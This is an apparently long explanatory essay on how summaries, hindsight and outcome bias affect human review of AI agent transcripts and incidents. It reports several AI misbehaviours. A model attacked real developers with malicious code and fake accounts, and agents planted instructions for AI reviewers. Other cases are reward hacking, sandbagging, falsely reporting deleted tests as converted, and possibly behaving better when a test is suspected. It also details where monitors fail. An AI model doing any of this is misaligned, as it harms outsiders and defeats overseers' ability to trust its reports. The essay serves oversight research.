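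Police officers face a similar change. Some American forces use software that drafts an officer's report from body-camera recordings, and the officer corrects and signs it. *From Weapons to Events* found that models can introduce many errors at this stage. In Spearing and colleagues' experiment, the people whose memory suffered read a finished report, whereas an officer was at the scene and is supposed to correct the draft. It is unclear how many errors officers would catch.

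A machine-drafted report may alter an officer's memory of an event or fill gaps in it. If a prosecutor reads the signed report before watching the footage, it may also affect what they look for. The prosecutor has more reason to believe an error the officer missed, because the report carries the signature of someone who was there. The same could happen when an analysis agent drafts an account of an incident and an investigator signs it. A safety team would take the investigator's name as a sign that a person had checked each claim against the transcript, even if the investigator had changed only 1% of the text.

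### Asylum interviews in the UK

The UK's Home Office, its interior ministry, uses machine summaries in decisions with much higher stakes. A caseworker deciding an asylum claim has to review the claimant's interview transcript, which can be 50 pages or longer. Since April 2026, all caseworkers have had a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that summarises the transcript, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The group campaigns on digital rights and wants the government to suspend the tool, but its figures come largely from the government's answers to members of Parliament and freedom-of-information requests.

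Officially, the summary never replaces the transcript. The minister Alex Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that it is an aid and that decision-makers must read all the evidence (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). Caseworkers are therefore like a safety reviewer who reads a summary first and then opens the transcript.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a 2024 pilot of a summary tool, with 334 cases in the group that used the tool and 95 in a comparison group. Quality reviewers checked a sample of decisions from each group and upheld similar proportions, so the Home Office concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed decisions. In interviews, none of the users felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions.

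This is the only evidence here on real decisions, but it is weaker than it appears. Specialists read every summary before the pilot used it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot could not have shown how a bad summary affects caseworkers. The evaluation does not give the number of decisions in the quality sample, and with so few comparison cases, a moderate effect could easily have been missed. The interviews add little because people, like the German junior lawyers who rolled dice, are poor judges of what has influenced them.

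The pilot's designers also left references to the transcript out of the summaries to keep the tool simple, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the whole transcript for its source. Of the 26 users who answered a survey, 77% felt the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% felt it contained the right amount of information.

Nobody screened every summary after the rollout. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports figures that the Home Office released in response to a freedom-of-information request. Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45, or 22%, failed. They then rechecked 56 summaries, and 30 failed. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* puts those 30 at 15% of the full sample. If the second check was more careful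 than the first, 15% may be the better estimate of how many were unfit for use.

Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the Home Office seems to have used different standards, so the tool did not necessarily get worse. The newer standard is more lenient about omissions in one respect. Under the marking rule that Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if the specialist finds it useless for getting oriented in the case or scores it low for factual consistency. Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. A clear and accurate summary that omitted a claimant's account of torture could therefore pass, unless the specialist decided that the omission made it useless.

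Users are unlikely to make up for this. Caseworkers could report a bad summary by email, and Illingworth found that they had sent seven reports in four months. The Home Office handles about 17,500 cases a month, so if each case had one summary, even a 1% failure rate would have produced around 700 bad ones in that time. Caseworkers either rarely notice problems or rarely report them. The claimant is best placed to spot a missing fact, but claimants can correct only the interview record and never see the summary.

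None of these documents identifies an asylum claim that the Home Office decided wrongly because of a summary. Many of the errors may do no harm if caseworkers read the whole transcript carefully. Illingworth doubts that all caseworkers do, because the time the Home Office reports saving was time spent reviewing transcripts.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned overseers to review the same agent transcripts with an accurate summary, a slanted summary or no summary. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues come closest, because their final study assigned people to different displays of real agent runs. But both displays contained the agent's own account, and the study did not vary that account's accuracy. Participants were also asked only whether an answer was correct, which someone can judge well while overlooking the agent's use of a password without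 permission.

The migration case could serve as one item in the missing experiment. All the reviewers would get the full 400-step transcript and the same amount of time. One group would first read a summary that mentioned the credential and identified the command that deleted the table. A second group would first read "migration complete, one table restored after an error", and a third would get no summary. The researchers would ask each reviewer whether the agent had gone beyond its permissions, and would record which steps the reviewer opened and how confident they were.

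Comparing reviewers who had the slanted summary with reviewers who had no summary would be especially useful. If those with the slanted summary found the credential less often, the summary would have made their review worse. If both groups found it equally often but reviewers with the accurate summary did better, the main problem would be that the slanted summary lacked help that the accurate one gave. Existing studies cannot separate these possibilities because hardly any include people who reviewed the full record without a summary.

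The experiment would need to be much larger than those so far. The final Magentic-UI study had 24 judgments of wrong answers per display, which is enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 35 percentage points in how often people catch a problem. Detecting a fall from 54% to 40% would require nearly 200 judgments in each group. The experiment would also need many runs with nothing wrong. Half of the answers in the Magentic-UI study were wrong, which gives people good reason to stay alert, whereas a safety reviewer may go weeks without seeing a serious problem.

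## How does knowing the outcome distort the review of an incident?

Unlike a reviewer making routine checks, an incident investigator already knows that the run went wrong, often from the first line of a summary. This knowledge can cause two errors. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as having been more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Psychologists have studied both for decades, but no published study appears to have tested for either in people who review AI incidents.

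### One war with four endings

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in a medical journal in 2003) reports the founding experiments on hindsight bias. In the best known, students read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group did not learn how the war ended. Each of the other four groups read a different outcome, presented as the true one.

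| Outcome | Average estimate without an ending | Average estimate from readers told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate without a settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Each ending seemed more likely to readers who believed it had happened, even if it was false. The ending also changed which facts in the account they considered relevant.

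It can be reasonable to raise an estimate of how likely an outcome was after learning that it happened, so in a second experiment Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. Their estimates were still too high. In a third experiment, people who knew the ending overestimated how likely it had seemed to other students who did not. They were largely unaware that knowing the ending had influenced them.

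Later researchers, including Roese and Vohs (2012), divide hindsight bias into three parts. The first is a misremembered forecast. In the migration case, an engineer who had put the risk of losing data at 5% might later remember having said 20%. The second is felt inevitability, such as a feeling that the loss was bound to happen once the agent had the password. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2005), a patient-safety digest from AHRQ PSNet, calls this "creeping determinism" when describing Fischhoff's results. The third is felt foreseeability, such as a belief that any competent person would have seen the loss coming. These can occur separately, since a hardware fault can seem inevitable afterwards even to someone who accepts that nobody could have foreseen it. Felt foreseeability probably matters most in an incident review, because blame depends on it.

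Knowing the outcome has a moderate effect on average. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) pooled 95 studies and found 0.39 standard deviations. With an effect that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate of its likelihood than about 65% of people who don't. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's experiments, with 890 participants, and two failed ones, including a preregistered study from 2025. Hindsight bias is well supported overall, but its size in a new setting such as transcript review is hard to predict.

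### When the patient dies

Baron and Hershey (1988) asked students to evaluate decisions others had made under uncertainty. In one case, a surgeon operated on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Students rated the decision lower if the man died than if he lived, although the odds were the same and they understood that they had all the relevant information the surgeon had. Students who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings. Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found that ratings differed by 0.77 standard deviations between good and bad outcomes.

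Knowing the outcome also affects professionals' judgment. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 anaesthetists 21 real cases in which a patient had suffered harm. For each case, they wrote a second version that changed only whether the harm was temporary or permanent. Each anaesthetist saw one version of each case and rated the care. The severity of the harm influenced the ratings in 15 of the 21 cases. Changing temporary harm to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing permanent harm to temporary raised it by 28 points.

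One defence of the anaesthetists is that a bad result can be evidence of facts the case description left out. If a patient suffers permanent injury, perhaps the doctor was slower than the notes suggest. This defence is stronger for someone reading a machine summary, since agents' reports do leave out important facts. But it justifies checking the transcript for the missing facts, not reaching a harsher verdict from the summary alone.

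### Two endings for the migration

An incident summary can encourage both biases by the steps it includes. It usually opens with the harm, then gives the steps that led there. It leaves out the paths the agent abandoned and most of the ordinary work. Suppose the agent in the migration case had opened 30 configuration files and rehearsed the migration on a test copy before it found the credential. A summary would probably mention only one of the files and leave out the rehearsal. Opening that file would look like a warning sign, although the agent had opened 29 others without causing harm.

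Fischhoff describes a similar problem in historians' work. In *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to his research, he credits Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, which examined how people blamed American leaders for missing signals that were buried in noise before the attack. A summary that omits the agent's routine steps removes the noise, so the reader cannot tell how hard the signals were to notice.

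Two summaries of the migration could both begin, "The agent found a production credential, used it without permission, deleted a table of live data, and restored it six minutes later." One ends, "No orders arrived in the meantime," and the other ends, "Four hundred orders arrived in the meantime, and the company lost them all." The agent did the same things in both. The last column of the table is an inference from the experiments above, not a result from AI incidents.

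| Question for the reviewer | Should the ending matter? | Likely effect of the worse ending |
|---|---|---|
| How much damage did the run do? | Yes | A higher estimate, correctly |
| Did the agent exceed its permissions? | No | A firmer "yes" and a harsher judgment of the agent |
| How likely was a loss when the agent used the credential? | Only slightly | A much higher estimate |
| Should the engineer have seen it coming? | No | "Yes" more often |
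| Was it reasonable to leave the agent unattended? | No | "No" more often |

The third answer is "only slightly" because one loss carries some information. Suppose the engineer had thought it equally likely that such a migration loses orders 1% of the time or 20% of the time, an average risk of 10.5%. After a loss, the higher figure becomes twenty times as likely as the lower one, and the average rises to about 19%. The engineer should use 19% when planning the next migration, but it would be hindsight bias to say they should have used it for this one.

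The better outcome can also mislead. If no orders arrive, the company may not hold a review at all, and nobody will examine the agent's use of the password.

### What did anyone know at the time?

Writers on accidents in aviation and medicine have long warned investigators against working backwards from the harm. Sidney Dekker, in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, compares the events leading to an accident to a tunnel. An investigator outside can see where it leads, while the people inside could see only what was around them. David Woods and Richard Cook call the account in which someone made an obvious mistake the "first story". They ask investigators to look beyond it for a second story that explains why the action made sense given the person's goals and information.

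Part of this work is easier with an AI agent than with a pilot, because the software records the text given to the agent at each step. That text is not the whole transcript. Suppose the engineer had written "ask before using live credentials" at step 40, and a handoff summary at step 200 omitted it. A reviewer who reads the full transcript would think the agent ignored the instruction, but by step 210 the agent no longer had it. The review should then examine how the summary came to omit the instruction.

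Dekker and Woods assume that people generally come to work to do a good job, so it is worth finding out why their actions made sense to them. This is harder with an AI agent, because its account of its own reasons may be biased towards finishing its task, and an investigator who retells the run from the agent's point of view may adopt that bias. A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, went wrong in a way that raised both problems.

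### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In July 2026 AISI was testing how well agents could retrieve hidden data from a practice computer network. It had given them open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking, as was standard in its cyber tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that the agents took on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs.

In the worst run, Claude Mythos 5 failed to solve the task by permitted means, then noticed that a machine in the practice network contacted GitHub. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model searched GitHub for a project that it believed the machine downloaded software from. The project belonged to developers with no link to the test. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.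 According to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026), the model continued after an outside developer publicly warned about the code. The maintainer never approved the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Outcome bias could make a reviewer too lenient here. If a tired maintainer had approved the code, the agent's conduct would have been the same, but the review would probably have been much harsher. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success, and only narrowly.

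The number 19 can also mislead a reader who has only a short summary. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* opens with the 19 actions, but AISI explains that they were not 19 separate incidents and that most came from one agent's sustained activity. The share of runs with unsanctioned actions better shows how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of 44. If the runs were independent, 9 out of 43 would be consistent with a true rate from about 11% to 35%. The uncertainty is greater than that because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

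A reviewer's judgment also depends on whether the summary describes AI agents in general or one model. A reviewer who reads that the failure occurred in ten of 122 runs may conclude that it is rare among AI agents, while one who reads that it occurred in nine of one model's 43 runs may conclude that it is frequent for that model. Both counts are correct, and a reviewer needs both to judge whether the main problem was the model or the test.

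### What could AISI have foreseen?

The people who set up the runs also made decisions that now look bad. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its security team discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general monitoring flagged traffic over Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. In some runs, an error in the instructions also prohibited the intended solution. The error does not fully explain the behaviour, since some agents acted the same way with correct instructions.

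Whether AISI should have known better depends on what was public at the time. A reviewer in December 2026 knows that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all attacked real systems. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack four days before the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but Anthropic did not publish its three incidents until 30 July, and Meta and Google disclosed theirs later. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, introduced AISI's report with "It happened again". That was a fair description in August, but a reader could easily conclude from it that AISI had ignored an established pattern.

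AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it particularly blames itself for not revisiting that judgment quickly enough as models improved. That criticism may be correct, or AISI may be judging itself with hindsight. Documents from before 25 July would be better evidence than recollections, especially any that show whether staff discussed the risk and what they expected.

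### Two accounts of the same transcripts

On 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the worst transcript in detail, then the other eight in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of those eight the model repeatedly tried to guess the password of the computer running the test, and in five it tried to plant instructions for AI code reviewers. Anthropic also replayed the attack with newer models.

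In AISI's account, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) concentrated on the worst transcript. The model had called the people it targeted "personas", and the researchers wanted to know whether it attacked because it had honestly mistaken them for part of the exercise. They made a handoff summary of the run at the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. They either let the model continue from each edited summary with simulated tools or asked it directly about the maintainer and the rules.

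With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it continued the task, it still attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that the attack would cause harm. For some of them, this gap between answers and actions nearly disappeared when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real instead of whether the attack would harm a real person.

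It is hard to say what the agent "knew". It had the relevant facts in its working memory and could draw the right conclusion from them when asked, but it did not act on that conclusion. Investigators would conclude that the agent understood the harm if they relied on its answers, but might conclude that it made an honest mistake if they relied on its commentary during the run.

Järviniemi and colleagues argue that it was closer to "motivated reasoning", in which the model favoured whatever conclusion let it continue. They identified 15 invalid arguments that models gave to show that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files. They found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real.

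They made this list knowing that the maintainer was real, so hindsight may have influenced which arguments they considered invalid. Fischhoff found that knowing the outcome changes which facts seem relevant. Most of their objections, though, don't depend on whether the maintainer was real. For example, a CLAUDE.md file would be weak evidence even if the maintainer had turned out to be simulated. People who don't know whether the maintainer was real could rate the same arguments to test whether hindsight affected the list.

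Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models showed far less of this behaviour. The teams shared and discussed findings during the work, so their agreement is not fully independent. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement. AISI's researchers, however, say they cannot rule out that the newer models held back because they suspected a test.

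The evidence comes from a second experiment with 100 invented scenarios, in which a model faced a hacking challenge after several failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of the runs where the researchers examined its reasoning, and newer Claude models did so much more often. The newer models may have behaved better because training fixed the problem, because they recognised the test, or both, and these figures can't show which. This matters to an incident reviewer because replacing the model is a remedy if training fixed the problem, but newer models that merely recognise tests could do the same thing outside one.

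### Running the incident again

Investigators of human accidents usually have a single case, because they cannot have the same surgeon repeat an operation on the same patient a hundred times with no memory of the first. They can come close to this with an AI agent by replaying the incident, so they can measure how likely the outcome was instead of relying on how likely it seems afterwards.

Suppose the company replays the migration 100 times from step 200, in a copy of its systems. The agent uses the password in 70 replays and deletes a live table in 12 of those. The true rate of deletion is then probably between 7% and 20%, so the deletion was neither inevitable nor extremely rare. In the other 58 runs, the agent made the same bad decision to use the password but didn't delete a live table. Luck partly determined whether a table was deleted, but the agent used the password in most runs,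 and a reviewer can judge that tendency without knowing how any particular run ended.

The starting point affects the result. If every unwanted outcome passes through one decision, then

P(outcome) = P(run reaches the decision) × P(outcome, given that the run reaches it)

AISI's replays of the incident began just before the model submitted the malicious code, so they measure only how likely the model was to submit it after reaching that point. For Mythos 5, that probability was close to 100%. The original attack on the project came from one run in 43. If no other run reached the same point, the probability of reaching it was about 2%, and so was the overall probability of the attack. A summary that reported only the replays would make the attack seem inevitable from the start, and so reinforce the hindsight bias that replays can help to correct.

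Replays can also test claims made in hindsight about what would have prevented an incident, such as the claim that a clear prohibition would have stopped the agent. Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the handoff summary, on top of the 16 other additions, telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays, compared with all 25 without the section. But only someone who knew about the planned attack could have written that section at that point. AISI could have written a general rule in advance and included it at the start of the run, but that might have worked better or worse.

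### What replays can't reproduce

No replay restores the original conditions exactly. AISI's researchers had another model invent the results of the agent's commands, to keep it off the real internet, and stopped each replay after 50 turns. They also counted preparing for an attack as continuing it. The original handoff summary had wrongly described real people as simulated, with words such as "persona" and "sim". The researchers replaced these words with neutral ones in all their experiments, so the replays show that Mythos 5 would attack without those labels, but not how much the labels contributed to the attack in July.

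The maintainer's behaviour is even harder to reproduce. Replays can measure how often an agent submits malicious code, but not how often a real person would approve it, and the harm depends on both. Even if the agent attacks in nearly every replay, reviewers learn little from that about how close the incident came to succeeding.

A model may also behave differently because it suspects a replay. It may attack more readily if it thinks its targets are simulated, which would make replays overstate the risk, or behave better if it thinks its alignment is being tested, which would make them understate the risk. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident for this reason. In the 100 scenarios, it correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If this trend continues, replays will become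 less informative about newer models unless investigators can make the replays more realistic.

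## Would overseers judge better without summaries?

Summaries can mislead reviewers in all these ways and still leave them better informed than they would be without them. An overseer without summaries would have time to read only a few transcripts in full and would know nothing about the rest.

### What summaries offer

The Hugging Face investigation shows why coverage matters. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board, and that 700 of these agents joined the attack. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Three people reading transcripts from start to finish for six days would have learned a lot about a handful of agents but might have missed how the agents worked together. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that by the end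 of the investigation, OpenAI was letting the investigators' analysis agents process 400 million tokens a minute. A person would need about ten working years to read one minute's worth.

A clear summary can also help people take in facts. Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, ran two experiments on AI summaries of historical events. In the first, 193 people read about the 1919 Seattle general strike in either a GPT-4o summary or a blog post by experts. In the second, about 1,900 people read about the strike and a student protest movement in either GPT-4o summaries or Wikipedia articles. In both experiments, readers of the AI summaries scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on factual questions, which puts a typical reader of the AI text above about 68% of those who read the human one. Telling people that an AI had written the text made no significant difference, and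 even politically slanted summaries led to higher scores than Wikipedia did.

We can learn little about omission from these results, because the researchers made sure every text contained the facts they asked about. In the first experiment, they gave GPT-4o the questions and answers before it wrote the summary. They also kept the texts to similar lengths, so they did not test a summary against a much longer record. The experiments are still good evidence that models write readable accounts, and a reviewer who faces 400 steps of commands and error messages would benefit from one.

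There is less evidence that summaries save time. The Home Office reported time savings in its asylum pilot, but only with summaries that specialists had already screened.

People also make mistakes when they work from the original evidence, as the brain-scan readers did without AI and the fingerprint examiners did without misleading context. Long logs probably tire readers and lead to more mistakes, though nobody appears to have measured how an overseer's accuracy changes over the course of a transcript.

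A machine's assessment can help people decide which transcripts to read. Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on a set of models that included three saboteurs. The automated auditor exposed only one of them. A person caught the other two after reading some of the transcripts that the system had scored as most concerning.

### A model with invented figures

A simple model makes it easier to weigh these benefits against the risk of omission. Suppose an agent has done something wrong, and its summary omits the misconduct with probability *o*. If the summary mentions it, the reviewer recognises it with probability *s*. If the summary omits it, the reviewer opens the transcript anyway with probability *c*, and then finds the misconduct with probability *d*. The chance of detection is

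detection = (1 − *o*)*s* + *ocd*

The figures in this paragraph are invented. With *o* = 0.1, *s* = 0.95, *c* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.5, detection is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. If a reviewer instead reads a random 5% of transcripts in full and finds misconduct in 80% of those that contain it, detection is only 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04.

The two reviewers could spend about the same time. If a summary takes one minute to read and a transcript takes twenty, reading a hundred summaries takes as long as reading five transcripts. The first reviewer needs extra time to open some of the transcripts, but opening them adds only 0.005 to detection. Almost all the benefit comes from the summaries that mention the misconduct.

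The value of *s* may be too high. Reviewers often fail to act on information they have, and agents' reports often mention a problem in too little detail for reviewers to recognise it. If *s* were 0.5, detection would fall to about 0.46, still far above 0.04. Every transcript in the model also gets a summary, whereas Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts.

Coverage no longer matters when an overseer has only one run to judge and time to read all of it. The detection rate is 0.8 if the overseer reads the transcript and 0.95 − 0.9*o* if they rely on the summary, so reading the transcript is better whenever the summary omits misconduct more than one time in six. The engineer deciding whether to accept the database migration is in this position, as is an investigator with one crucial transcript.

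### When omissions follow a pattern

The omission rate for the most important cases can be much higher than the average. For example, 50 of 1,000 cases of misconduct might be serious. If the summaries omit 100 cases, including 40 of the serious ones, *o* is still 0.1, but the omission rate for serious cases is 0.8.

| | Minor | Serious | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Omitted from the summary | 60 | 40 | 100 |
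| Detected | about 848 | about 12 | 860 |

Overall detection is still 0.86, but the reviewer catches only 23% of the serious cases. A company that measured only overall detection would think its reviews were working well.

Serious misconduct can be easier to summarise than minor misconduct, since a deleted table is more conspicuous than a skipped test. But summaries probably omit more misconduct in long runs, which are also the ones people are least able to read. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) cites Martin and Roger's finding that leading models miss subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. A model that missed 3% of such actions in short transcripts would miss 6% to 90% of them in long ones.

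A second summary would be an easy remedy if omissions were random. Two independent summaries would both omit the misconduct only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), and detection would rise from 0.86 to 0.94. But if the same model always leaves out the same things, a second summary would not improve detection.

Kezendirane's experiment includes an extreme case of a model judge repeating the same mistake. An agent had to process a list of orders, and its visible score was the share of listed orders it had marked complete. In 25 scripted runs, the agent left two of its four required orders unfinished, then raised its score from 50% to 67% by adding and completing two unrelated orders. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, judged each run under four combinations of instructions and evidence. It flagged none of the runs, even when the instructions defined manipulation as raising the score without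 making real progress.

The same model had missed 5 of 14 attempts at kinds of cheating that its instructions described. If it had missed the new trick at random at that rate, the chance of missing all 25 would have been less than one in a billion. The misses show that asking the model again, or asking it differently, may not help. But all 25 runs came from one script, so they test only one trick and can't be used to estimate how often a model has such a blind spot.

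A keyword search found mentions of the extra orders in 82 of Gemini's 100 explanations, but Gemini treated the runs as unfinished work. An overseer who read those explanations might have spotted the cheating, but the suspicion scores alone would have given them no reason to look.

If a summariser always omits a kind of misconduct, *o* is 1 and detection is *cd*. With the original figures this is 0.05, about the same as from reading a random 5% of transcripts. But a reassuring summary may lower *c*, since people can grow more confident without becoming more accurate. If the reviewer opened only one transcript in fifty, detection would be 0.01, and reading at random would catch four times as much.

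Omissions are especially likely to follow a pattern when the agent under review writes the summary. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that had to convert a set of software tests. It deleted one that it couldn't convert, noted this in its reasoning, and then reported "Integration Tests Converted" with a green check mark. Severe misrepresentation of success occurred in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, as did severe evasion of monitoring.

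A model that checks the agent's work can be misled by the same confident wording. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied agents that claimed to have finished a task when the system's state showed they had not. Model judges treated a confident closing message as evidence of success. In another set of tasks, where agents wrote no closing message, the judges treated long and complex sequences of actions as evidence of success. Their best score on those tasks was 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The analysis agents in the Hugging Face investigation were not reviewing their own runs, but Wijk and colleagues warned that they often adopted the perspective of the agent in the transcript.

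If a self-report omitted misconduct 60% of the time and its confident tone reduced *c* to 0.02, the detection rate would be 0.39. This is still much better than reading 5% of transcripts at random, but less than half the rate calculated from the original figures.

### AI auditors and false alarms

The model so far does not penalise false alarms. A summariser that described every run as suspicious would never omit misconduct, but it would be useless. Hall and Thompson studied this trade-off between missed misconduct and false alarms by having AI models audit agent transcripts that people had already labelled.

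The transcripts came from MALT, a dataset of 10,919 runs that METR (2025) assembled to test its own monitors. The misconduct was mainly *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and *sandbagging*, in which it deliberately performs below its ability. Hall and Thompson repeated METR's tests with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had used, and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused.

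When the threshold was set so that auditors wrongly flagged 5% of harmless runs, the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' news report *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives the figures as about 98% and 71–81%. In one run, OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that graded its work so that every answer would pass, and all the auditors caught it.

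METR's best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging at the same false-alarm rate. OpenTools attributes the 98% to GPT-5, which was also METR's best monitor, so newer models do not explain the whole improvement. Both figures are uncertain because METR found only 103 natural examples of reward hacking. Most of the sandbagging was artificial. METR had instructed a model to sabotage its work, then removed mentions of the instruction from its reasoning.

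Monitors sometimes miss obvious cases too. In one of METR's examples, an agent asked to speed up a program altered the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had improved the program "without manipulating the scoring script, mocking timers, or exploiting the environment". A reviewer who relied on that explanation would have been falsely assured that the agent had not tampered with the timing.

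The number of false alarms depends on how common misconduct is. If a share *p* of runs contain misconduct, the auditor catches a share *t* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then

share of flags that are correct = *pt* ÷ (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If 2% of 100,000 transcripts contain misconduct, an auditor that flags 98% of bad runs (*t* = 0.98) and 5% of clean ones (*f* = 0.05) catches 1,960 of the 2,000 bad runs and raises 4,900 false alarms. Only 29% of its flags are correct. OpenTools reports a somewhat better ratio, with 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. If only one run in 10,000 contains misconduct, the auditor in this example raises about 5,000 false alarms and catches about ten bad runs.

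Even so, the auditor in the first example reduces the reading by 93%, from 100,000 transcripts to 6,860. Whether that is manageable depends on the organisation. METR estimated that its staff could handle a 5% false-alarm rate during an evaluation, but a company with millions of runs could not.

False alarms may also make people worse at recognising real ones. No published study appears to have measured this in people who review agent transcripts, but they have a clear incentive to dismiss flags without looking. A reviewer who dismissed every flag would be right 71% of the time in the first example and 99.8% of the time in the second. If tired reviewers dismissed three in ten correct flags, the detection rate would fall from 98% to 69%. Anthropic's reviewers have already dismissed some correct flags.

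A correct flag with a wrong explanation is particularly easy to dismiss. In Kezendirane's experiment, a small Llama model flagged all 25 runs that Gemini excused. With the plain action log as evidence, it flagged none of 25 similar-looking honest runs. But every explanation it gave for the correct flags wrongly claimed that the agent had removed required orders. A reviewer who checked the log would find no removal and might well close the case.

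Training an auditor to find more problems can make its reports less reliable. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) found that auditors rewarded simply for finding concerning behaviour learned to invent alarming findings or report conclusions they had not established. Rewards that compared two investigations of the same model worked better, and the researchers had to include models with nothing hidden to keep false alarms rare.

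### Which tasks need the raw record?

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but are not suitable where it is important to catch nearly every case. Errors do less harm to an estimate because the overseer can correct for them. If auditors flag a share *q* of all runs, the true share of misconduct is

*p* = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*t* − *f*)

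In the example with 2% misconduct, auditors flag 6.86% of runs, and the formula recovers the 2%. But it needs accurate values for *t* and *f*. If the auditor's true false-alarm rate were 4% and the company believed it was 5%, the company would report 2% when the real figure was about 3%.

Summaries also suit a first pass through a large collection of transcripts, when reviewers could skim everything but read very little of it closely. They also help reviewers find a known event in a long run, because a reviewer whom the summary leads to the wrong step can see the mistake and keep looking.

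The raw transcript is better when the decision concerns one run and the stakes justify the time, for example when an investigator must establish whether an agent had permission, what it knew, or in what order it acted. A few missing words can change any of these answers. The transcript is also better for clearing an agent of suspicion, because a summary that mentions no misconduct is weak evidence that none occurred. An organisation that wants to discover unfamiliar kinds of misconduct needs people to read some transcripts that no model has flagged, since its summariser may omit the same thing every time.

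Even the full transcript may not reveal sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately underperforms. METR warns that such an agent could look just like a weaker model, so an overseer may have to compare its results across many tasks.

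## How can routine review be designed to limit distortion?

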